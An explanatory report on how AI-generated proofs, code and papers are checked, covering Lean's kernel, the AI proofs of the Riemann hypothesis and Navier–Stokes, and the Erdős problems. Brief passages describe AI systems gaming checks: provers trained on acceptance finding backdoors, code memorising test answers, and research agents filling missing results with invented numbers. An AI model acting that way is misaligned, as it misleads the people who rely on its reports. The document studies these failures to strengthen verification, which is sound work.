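# AI-Generated Research With and Without a Formal Checker: The Record, and What It Predicts for Alignment Research

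## How AI-generated results are checked

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, computer programs and whole scientific papers, some with hardly any human help. These results need to be checked before anyone builds on them. Proofs and some programs can be verified by a checker, which is software that accepts a result only if it meets fixed, explicit rules. Readers have to judge most other research themselves. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, depends mostly on readers' judgement, and AI agents now do part of it. The record of AI-generated research in other fields, with and without a checker, is some of the best evidence of how that is likely to go.

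### Lean, the kernel and Mathlib

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a mathematical proof, once a person or an AI system has written the statement and its proof in a formal language. The one that matters most for AI is Lean, which is also a programming language. Older ones include Coq, Isabelle and Mizar. Leonardo de Moura created Lean in 2013, and the non-profit Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) has developed it since 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About*. Most Lean proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. In June, Lean FRO (2026) counted more than 270,000 theorems in Mathlib, from over 750 contributors.

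The theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even shows how this works. Here it is in Lean, adapted from Lean FRO's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*.

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨t, ht⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨s + t, by rw [hs, ht, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

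The first line defines a natural number n as even if n = 2k for some k. The formal statement, which is the exact proposition the proof has to establish, runs from the word "theorem" to the ":=" sign. In English, the statement is that if m and n are natural numbers, and m is even (assumption hm) and n is even (assumption hn), then m + n is even.

The last three lines are the proof, and they follow the usual argument on paper. Since m is even, m = 2s for some s, and the first "obtain" line extracts s and this equation. The next line does the same for n and t. The final line gives s + t as the number whose double is m + n and proves it with three rewrites, which replace m with 2s, replace n with 2t, and multiply out 2(s + t). Both sides of the equation are then identical, which completes the proof.

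Commands such as "obtain" and "rw" are tactics, small programs that build pieces of a proof. Each tactic outputs a proof term, a fully explicit record of the argument. The kernel is a small part of Lean whose only job is to check whether each step in that record follows from the axioms and earlier results. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten the soundness of the system, as Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference* points out. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the proof term to a certificate in cryptography, since a human, a tactic or an AI may have found it and the check is the same. The same procedure checked both the three lines above and the roughly 17 million lines of Lean in the AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that no human could read through those 17 million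 lines.

### Wrong steps, blanks and extra axioms

If the last line of the proof offered s + t + 1 instead of s + t, the rewrites would leave an equation whose two sides differ by 2, and Lean would stop with an error. In a smaller example from de Moura, one proves that 3 is odd by supplying a k with 3 = 2k + 1. Lean accepts the proof if k is 1, but if k is 2 it prints a message that 3 = 2 × 2 + 1 is false. The second attempt fails even though 3 is odd, so a rejected proof is no evidence that the theorem is wrong.

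A missing proof is easier to miss than a wrong step. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that can stand in for any proof. If someone replaces the three lines of proof above with "sorry", Lean still accepts the file, with a warning that the declaration uses "sorry". This is useful in large projects, where people lay out a chain of smaller theorems first and fill in the proofs later. But a theorem whose own proof is finished can depend on one whose proof is not. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor shows its double check mark next to a theorem even when something that theorem depends on contains a "sorry".

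The command "#print axioms" reveals the gap. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the command lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms. If any part of the proof relies on "sorry", the list includes "sorryAx", an axiom that, as Lean FRO's *Axioms* puts it, "can be used to prove anything". Users can also declare their own axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are true. Someone who declares a false axiom can then prove 2 = 5 in one line. The fact that a proof compiles is therefore little evidence for the theorem until someone has checked the list.

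Lean FRO recommends even more suspicion of AI-written proofs, and its guidance puts unreviewed ones in the same class as deliberately malicious proofs. The reason is that developers train many of these systems by rewarding accepted proofs, and the mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by de Moura (2026) in *Lean*, warns that this kind of training is very good at finding backdoors. The strictest procedure uses a tool named Comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, rechecks the exported proof with the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

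The checker is software and has had bugs. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described one, since patched, that let Lean display a bogus short proof of the theorem as checked. The main protection is to check proofs with several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, since they are unlikely to share a mistake. Lean FRO's *Lean Kernel Arena* runs about three dozen kernels on a common set of tests, including 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejects all 97, while several of the others accept a few.

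### What the kernel certifies

This machinery certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel cannot check whether that statement means what its author intended.

If the definition in the example is changed so that n is "even" when there is some k with n = k, every number is even. The theorem keeps its name and wording, a shorter proof works, and the kernel accepts it. Mistakes in real formal statements are harder to spot, because the definitions are long and refer to other definitions. Some differences between definitions are harmless. A walkthrough of this theorem by ZIB (2024), a research institute in Berlin, uses Mathlib's definition, where n is even if n = r + r for some r. This is equivalent to the example's original definition, but someone has to look it up to know that. According to De Moura, AI will write proofs and even draft statements, but a human will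 still have to read the formal statement and confirm that it is the intended one.

The kernel also does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich notes in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* that Lean will readily certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

### Verified code

The same method works for software. A program replaces the mathematical objects, and a specification, which formally describes what the program must do, replaces the theorem statement. A proof then shows that the program meets the specification on every possible input.

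In early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean. It then proved that compressing data with the Lean version and decompressing it gives back exactly the original, for any data up to a size limit and at any compression level. No amount of testing could guarantee this. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed output to be smaller than the input, so a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it.

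A specification can be a simple program instead of a statement in mathematical language. De Moura wrote an inefficient function of a few lines that applies an operation to every item in a tree, then asked an AI for a version that avoids ordinary recursion, with a proof that both compute the same thing. The AI returned about 70 lines. The original function was the specification, and a person can read a slow, simple program much more easily than a fast one.

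Proofs about code also cover only that code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing the verified zlib, which means running it on many generated inputs to try to make it fail. jmason.ie (2026), a blog that excerpts the post, reports 105 million runs with no memory errors in the verified application code. The fuzzing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. On the whole this is a good result for verification, though bugs in unverified layers can still cause crashes for users.

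### Four kinds of check, from strictest to loosest

Formal proof is the strictest check. It catches any false step, in every case the statement covers. Tao found a slip in one of his own papers this way. A step required n − 3 to be positive, but he had assumed only that n was greater than 2, so the step failed at n = 3. Formal proof doesn't check anything outside the statement. It also requires a statement precise enough to write in a formal language such as Lean, and much research has none. For example, there is no agreed way to express "this training method makes models more honest" in Lean.

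The next method is to run a test suite, which feeds a program chosen inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. A benchmark does much the same for AI models and methods, with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. Both count as checkers under the definition above, but their rules cover only a sample of cases. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) describes Anthropic's AI-written C compiler, 100,000 lines that parallel agents produced in two weeks. It could boot Linux and compile several large databases, and nobody was proving it correct, according to the paper. Such a compiler clearly works on some large programs, but it may still mistranslate the next one. A program can also pass tests by storing the expected answers, which is a greater concern when its author is an AI trained to pass them. On benchmarks, a high score may not reflect the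 ability that the benchmark's name suggests.

Re-running a paper's code is a looser check still. Suppose a machine-learning paper reports that a new training method raises accuracy from 71% to 74%. Running the code shows whether it produces those two numbers. That exposes figures that nobody computed, code that does not work and, if the run is repeated with different random seeds, a gain that was due to luck. But a re-run also repeats the paper's mistakes. The 74% may be too high because test questions leaked into the training data, or the 71% too low because the researchers barely tuned the older method, and the re-run will reproduce either error. Because training involves randomness, the numbers rarely match to the last digit, so someone has to decide how close is close enough, a judgment that checking a proof with the kernel does not require. Re-running also requires that the code is available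 and that somebody will pay for the computing time.

Reading the paper is the loosest check, and the only one that applies to every result. Only a reader can judge whether a conclusion follows from an experiment, whether the comparison was fair, and whether the question was worth answering. Formal proofs need a reader too, at least for the statement and its definitions, though the reader can then skip the proof. But a reader sees only what is on the page, where invented numbers look just like measured ones. Mathematicians could in principle verify every line of a proof, but they tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust, as the Simons Foundation article describes. Even the author of a proof can be unsure of it. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, still had doubts about a theorem he had spent much of 2019 on, so in 2020 he asked for a formalization, a translation of the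 proof into a formal language. A team led by Johan Commelin completed it in Lean and needed only minor corrections.

### Automated research systems and fabrication

An automated research system is an AI system that chooses an idea, runs experiments and writes the paper with little or no human help. Most such systems work on machine learning, where the whole experiment is code. Typically, a language model starts from a broad topic, proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they have been tried, and picks one. It writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again until something works. It then collects the results, draws the figures and writes the text. Often another model acts as a peer reviewer, and the system uses its comments to revise the paper. The system may also keep an execution log, which records what it actually ran and the results.

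The weak point is the step where results are copied from the log into the text. The model that writes the paper should take its numbers from the log, but a basic design doesn't enforce this. If an experiment crashed or never ran, a language model can still fill the empty table cell with a plausible figure. The finished paper may show no sign of this, whereas an unproved step in Lean leaves "sorryAx" in the list of axioms.

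Fabrication here means a mismatch between what a paper reports and what its code does or produces, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a paper may report an average over five runs when the code did one, or describe a component of the method that the code does not contain. Although the word usually implies fraud in human science, it does not here, because it is often unclear whether an AI system intended anything, and the harm to someone who relies on the number is the same either way. The definition excludes honest mistakes in the experiment itself, such as a badly designed test whose output the paper reports accurately. Finding fabrication requires comparing the paper with its code and, where one exists, the execution log. Reading the paper alone will catch only obvious cases, such as a table whose numbers contradict the text.

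## Two Millennium Prize problems proved by AI and checked in Lean

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven open questions, the Millennium Prize Problems. AI systems settled two of them in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, and a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. In both cases mathematicians' confidence rests mainly on a Lean proof. The Riemann hypothesis proof was released only in Lean, while OpenAI also published a paper, which turned out to differ from its Lean proof.

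### A proof without a paper

The zeta function is defined by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum converges, and it can be extended to every complex number s except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Many results in number theory assume this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, because the zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread.

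Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof in a four-page note on his website. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and published it only as a Lean library, which has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Serious work began on October 6, and the breakthrough came on November 15. A day later, Alpöge and Claude had also proved a more general version.

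The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note's sketch of the idea. Mathematicians had already proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One argument, due to Stepanov, uses multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial vanishes at a point, which can be found from its derivatives. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the argument does not carry over directly. Alpöge says he steered the work toward a setting where a substitute might exist. Claude then proposed building the substitute from a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have length √X.

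People would normally be very suspicious of a claim like this. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Anthropic was about to go public, so it had a commercial interest in the news. Mint (2026) reports that Alpöge asked the chief executive whether he could announce the proof. Alpöge also admitted that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics."

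### One day of checking

On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a joint statement that they had full confidence in the proof. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints in full. The communities applied four criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog on November 12, eight days before the release, so nobody could have chosen them to suit this proof. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, ran his own checks and published a log of them.

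First, dozens of people compiled the library without errors, and all got the same export file, the raw record of definitions and proof terms that Lean can write after compiling. This rules out a fluke on one machine or a doctored copy of the files, but not a gap in the proof.

Volunteers next checked that the library proves the Riemann hypothesis and not a different statement with the same name. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis, which is short once the zeta function is defined: for every complex number s, if zeta of s is zero, s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The volunteers wrote a small file that imports only Mathlib and isolates this statement. They then used two independent tools, Comparator and the comparison mode of a checker named con-leche, to confirm that the statement of Alpöge's theorem is exactly Mathlib's.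 Isolating the statement matters because a symbol could be redefined anywhere in the 17-million-line library before the final theorem.

Sutherland ran the comparison on five theorems, the Riemann hypothesis and four related results. One of the four is the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof covers all Dirichlet L-functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a report on the Russian site ixbt.com, points out that the proof does not cover the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians conjecture the same thing. Alpöge expects to extend the method with more time.

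According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Sutherland found that all five theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This means that none of them depends on an unfinished proof or an added assumption.

The last check was on the proof itself, and it again used the export file. Compiling a Lean source file runs code in that file, so a hostile file could in principle tamper with the check, whereas an export file contains no code to run. Sutherland gave the export to nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, which accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and to con-leche, which took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third program, lean4lean, checked the library module by module. Five modules hit a limit on computation steps but passed when Sutherland raised it.

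Unusually, two of the checkers that the communities used, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs, relative to ordinary set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. These proofs address the possibility that Lean's logic itself is flawed. Extra kernels alone would not, because every kernel that faithfully implemented the flawed logic would accept the same bad proof.

The communities list Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export by November 21, but Sutherland's log, as *Гипотеза Римана* describes it, shows the kernel still checking the full export on November 22. Perhaps someone else's run finished earlier. The discrepancy matters little, because the independent checkers had already accepted the whole export and, according to unwire.hk, Sutherland had also replayed every module through the kernel.

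### Why a day was enough

A referee ordinarily has to follow an argument to know whether it works. With the Riemann proof, people had to understand only the statement, which number theorists had understood for 167 years. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how the statement was added to Mathlib, before there was an AI proof to accommodate. Checking the proof then took only computing time, about three minutes with the fastest checker. The check did not depend on Alpöge's understanding of his own proof or on Anthropic's stock market plans.

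Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft proof of the same theorem, written without AI assistance, offers a rough comparison. It runs to more than 900 pages of ordinary mathematics, and he shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The comparison is imperfect because Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready, but nobody would expect readers to settle even a finished manuscript of that length in a day.

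Understanding AI also writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. That is nearly right, but the proof could also fail to establish the Riemann hypothesis if Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong. This is very unlikely. Loeffler and Stoll's project developed the theory of zeta and related functions far enough to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a classical result on primes in arithmetic progressions, and that work would probably have exposed a bad definition. Specialists had also vetted the statement. Sutherland then tested whether Alpöge's proof could yield other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a sensible way to catch a subtly wrong definition.

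The speed was possible because the question was famous and precise, its formal statement was already in a public library, and experts had reviewed that statement when nothing was at stake. A new theorem about newly defined objects would have none of these advantages, and the slow part of checking it would be reading the definitions.

The proof has been checked, but no mathematician yet understands it, according to HeadTopics' *167年の難問「リーマン予想」、40日で「証明」 コンピューターに人間の理解追い付かず*, a repost from the newspaper Sankei. Alpöge first said it was 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke. He concedes that the Lean code contains a lot of obvious garbage but says it compiles anyway. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the community can condense the proof to fewer than 10,000 readable pages, and possibly fewer than 1,000, according to HeadTopics' *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*.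 Mathematicians expect that to take months.

The Clay Institute is slower still, because its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, then a wait of at least two years, then general acceptance among mathematicians. Its website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on November 22, but the institute has since moved it to a list of "active" problems, according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. A Lean library is not a journal article, but the institute's board can relax the publication rule on the recommendation of its scientific advisers.

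### Navier–Stokes: 88 hours to prove, 17 to formalize

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid, treated as continuous matter rather than separate molecules. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters to predict the weather. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem description lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them settles the problem. According to statements A and B, motion without an outside force always stays smooth, while according to C and D, it can break down under some smooth outside force.

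OpenAI proved C and D and published the result as a 166-page paper and a Lean proof. The fluid in its example starts at rest. A smooth force sets up a vortex that spirals inward and stretches. The vortex's core shrinks and speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff heard a rumor on September 1 that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones, using an internal model much stronger than GPT-6 Astra, the company's best public model at the time. They gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that would confirm smoothness and gave others the versions that would refute it. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that solutions of the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity,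 can develop a singularity without any outside force. Staff then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and shared the most useful findings between groups. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch, having sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens.

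GPT-6 Astra then needed 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on the blog johndcook.com, estimates that the same job would take 132,800 person-hours by hand, or about 66 years for one person working full time. A reader's comment under the post estimates OpenAI's computing bill for the formalization at one or two million dollars, roughly a tenth of what the human labor would cost. These estimates are loose, but even if they were off by a factor of ten, nobody before 2026 would have formalized a new proof of this size before announcing it.

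Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians are confident in the result because of the Lean check. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University have since announced a stronger solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, on the same day as the Riemann announcement.

### Where the Lean proof leaves the paper

OpenAI describes its Lean code as a formalization of the results in the paper, but *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the two in detail in October and found that Lean has not checked the paper.

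Bastounis and colleagues begin with a toy case, the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true because p(x) = (x + 1)(x − 1)², and both factors are non-negative in that range. They wrote a wrong proof that swaps the two roots and claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this formula gives −1, while p(0) is 1. Its first factor is also negative for every x below 1, so the conclusion would not follow even if the formula were right. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument as a Lean proof. The model returned a proof that used the correct factorization instead, so Lean's acceptance of it did not confirm the written argument.

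This happens because of how the task is set up. The AI starts with a correct formal statement and a written proof, drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, and revises it until Lean accepts it. If the written proof has a gap, the AI has to find a way around it before Lean will accept the Lean proof, but the gap stays in the paper because no step compares the finished Lean proof with the written one.

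Lemma 8.6 is the clearest example from the real proof. It concerns functions of two periodic variables and an operator N, which differentiates a function in the fixed direction (√2 − 1, 1). The lemma runs N backwards. Given a smooth function F whose average is zero, it finds the function N⁻¹F whose derivative in that direction is F, and it limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest value that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For every m, the two versions are:

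- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ is at most a constant times ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ is at most a constant times ‖F‖ₘ₊₅.

The paper's requirement of four extra derivatives comes from counting powers of |k|. F can be split into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Applying N multiplies each wave by a number proportional to (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂, so undoing N means dividing by that number. Because √2 is irrational, the number is zero only at k = 0, but it can be small enough that the division enlarges a wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges the wave by another factor of |k| to the power m. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as |k| to the power −(m + 4), so after both enlargements each wave has size about |k|⁻³. Roughly R waves have |k| close to R, so the total behaves like the sum over R of R × R⁻³ = R⁻², and that sum is finite. With three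 extra derivatives it would behave like the sum of 1/R, which is infinite, so four is the fewest for which this argument works.

The Lean proof instead uses a general-purpose lemma about such sums, which takes four derivatives to get a remainder of order −4. Dividing by the small number uses a fifth. The result is weaker than the paper's. ‖F‖ₘ₊₅ includes everything in ‖F‖ₘ₊₄ plus one more order of derivatives, so it is at least as large, and the paper's inequality implies Lean's but not the reverse. Bastounis and colleagues found the same five derivatives in several other places in the code.

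The paper's version of the lemma, with four, is very probably correct, since the power count above is a standard argument and it works. The Lean proof of the main theorem needs only the weaker version, with five. Lean has certified only that weaker version, so a mathematician who wants to use the version with four in other work has to check it like any other lemma.

In their other example, the method differs as well as the bound. Near its end, the paper proves that two solutions of the constructed problem must coincide, and one step bounds how much the difference between their pressures can contribute. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of the difference between the velocities. Lean's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and neither bound can replace the other. To get its bound, the paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz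 transforms. The Lean proof avoids that theorem by using an easier fact about the same operators, which requires an extra derivative. The AI probably took this route because it had to prove everything from Mathlib upward, though Bastounis and colleagues do not say so. Lean's bound is better in one respect, because it holds at every moment, while the paper's holds at almost every moment.

Two examples from 166 pages are too few to show how common such differences are. Bastounis and colleagues stop at two because comparing a paper with its Lean code by hand is slow, but they expect OpenAI's Euler proof to have the same problem. They also asked GPT-6 Astra about each passage, and it correctly described the mismatch in a little over three minutes. Their questions named the passage and the suspected mismatch, so this does not test whether a model would notice one unprompted. It does suggest that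 a model could do a first search of the whole paper quickly.

"Mistranslation" is a harsh word for some of this. People who formalize proofs by hand also change the argument when another route is easier in Lean, and few would call that a fault. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that anything in OpenAI's paper is wrong. They object to treating the paper as verified, and they are right. The distinction matters more when an AI has written the paper, because a fluent but false intermediate step is the sort of error to expect there. The paper still needs referees, even though Lean has checked the theorem.

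### Is faithful translation uncomputable?

Bastounis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that faithfully translating ordinary mathematics into Lean is, in general, harder than any computational problem. If this applied to ordinary papers, no amount of effort could close the gap between a paper and its Lean proof.

Their argument starts with a textbook author who picks a polynomial from a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation built from that polynomial has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, then n does not exist, r is undefined, and a faithful translator ought to refuse the passage.

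Lean does not force a refusal when a problem refers to a number that does not exist. For example, the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 always has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so there is no smallest n for which it is unsolvable. Mathlib's function for the least element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1 without warning, proves the identity, and passes Lean's check.

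A reliable translator therefore has to determine whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this for every polynomial on the list if the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n. A program would fail even if it had access to answers to the halting problem, the classic example of a question no program can always decide. They can make the problem as hard as they like by adding more layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition.

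The proof looks sound, but the theorem is about one program that must give the right answer for an infinite family of passages, so it has no direct bearing on any single passage. The halting problem is similar in that no program can decide for every program whether it will stop, yet people routinely prove that a particular program stops. For the equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0, one line shows that n does not exist. The theorem also applies only to a translator that must always give either a faithful translation or a verdict that none is possible. It does not cover a translator that may answer "I can't tell", or a careful human translator, who would ask the author for a proof that n exists, which a competent mathematical paper would already contain.

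Neither mismatch in the Navier–Stokes paper involves an undecidable question. Every object in Lemma 8.6 is well defined, and a person or a model can see the difference between four and five by reading both versions. The differences arose because nobody required the Lean proof to follow the paper. A team that wanted a verified paper could formally state each lemma exactly as printed, have people approve the statements, and require a Lean proof of each one. The AI could still replace the arguments between the lemmas, but it couldn't change the lemmas themselves. People would have to read a lot for a paper of this length, whereas for the Riemann proof they only had to vet one statement, which was already in Mathlib. Having other AI systems vet the statements instead is risky for now. Bastounis and colleagues cite a project at Meta in which AI reviewers approved translations that Lean experts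 soon rejected.

The Riemann proof will run into the same difficulty in reverse, as people translate it from Lean into English. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has already released a draft explanation of its methods, and others will surely follow. The theorem is not in doubt, because Lean has checked the proof, but readers still have to check whether each explanation describes the Lean proof correctly and whether its own steps hold. Bastounis and colleagues argue that translating a Lean proof back into English needs the same comparison. Weeks before Alpöge's release, they wrote that an incomprehensible proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be worth less than a readable one, because mathematicians want the techniques at least as much as the answer.

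### Other computer-checked results of autumn 2026

These two proofs were among several AI results in mathematics between September and early December. In early September Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, ahead of Kevin Buzzard's long-running project. Mathematicians had accepted the theorem since the 1990s, so only the formalization was new. On October 26 OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof, but Douglas, Gross and colleagues, writing for the committee in November, said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it builds on, which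 proof checkers do not test. On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n to the power 2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier reported that month that outside researchers had re-proved the faster method and that the exponent itself has a formal proof in Lean. On December 2 Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of class groups, which are objects in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and a computer checked the main theorems.

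## Erdős problems attempted with and without a checker

Each of those results is a single success, so they are a poor basis for comparison. The Erdős problems are more useful because AI systems have attempted hundreds of questions from the same list, some in ordinary prose and some in Lean. The comparison is still rough, since the systems and the selections of problems differ.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions, many of them in number theory and combinatorics. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website. By August 2026 it listed 565 problems as solved and 652 as open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains that "open" roughly means only that at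 least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

So even a correct proof may have little value. It may answer a question Erdős did not mean to ask, or repeat a result published decades ago, and Lean would not detect either problem.

### Ten solutions that GPT-5 had looked up

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Weil later deleted the post, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Bloom called the claim a "dramatic misrepresentation", as quoted in RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026).

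OpenAI's fuller account the next month, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), was accurate. In it, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list the ten as problems whose published solutions GPT-5 had located. This was useful because mathematicians had been wasting effort on problems that were already solved. But formalizing all ten solutions in Lean would not have exposed the mistake in Weil's post. The kernel would have accepted them, because it checks whether a proof is valid and not whether it is new.

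### 700 problems in prose

Two months later, from December 2 to 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini Deep Think model, on all 700 problems then marked open. Aletheia writes its solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and its verifier reads that prose and screens out solutions that look wrong. Mathematicians then graded the rest.

| Stage | Problems |
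|---|---|
| Marked open and attempted | 700 |
| Passed Aletheia's own verifier | 212 |
| Received a definite grade from mathematicians | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct and an answer to the intended question | 13 |
| Also new, as far as anyone knows | 4 |

The graders marked the other 12 responses as ambiguous, for instance because the question was too open-ended. The AI verifier had wrongly accepted all 137 flawed solutions. More than two thirds of the accepted solutions that people could grade were wrong.

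Most of the first-round graders were not experts in the relevant area. They worked quickly, accepting some noise, and left 27 candidates for a smaller group of specialists to review. The specialists consulted outside experts when a proof was right but might not be new. The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions, which gives some idea of the labor behind the table. Even so, Feng and colleagues say they could not have read Aletheia's answers to all 700 problems.

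Other projects have found that prose takes just as much work to grade. First Proof is a test in which AI systems attempt research problems whose solutions nobody has published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that First Proof's second round used thirty expert referees for 39 submissions, with two or three on each. Referees have to repeat that work for every new AI system.

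Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first solution to problem 1051 and disagreed about one important step, which Aletheia had justified with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four thought this acceptable and the fifth thought it too loose. They argued without reaching agreement, so the paper uses the output of a different run for this problem.

Kevin Barreto, one of the paper's authors, has since formalized the theorem in Lean, which settles that it is correct. An automated system described in *LeanMarathon* (2026) later formalized the four main theorems of a follow-up paper, with no "sorry" left in the code. As with Navier–Stokes, a Lean proof of the theorem does not show that the disputed paragraph in the written argument was good enough.

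### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 correct solutions were worthless because they relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős could not have intended. Most of these misreadings came from ambiguous conventions. Bloom's site explains how it uses certain technical terms, but nobody had given Aletheia those explanations, so it often picked another legitimate meaning that made the problem easy. In other cases, the site or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated it.

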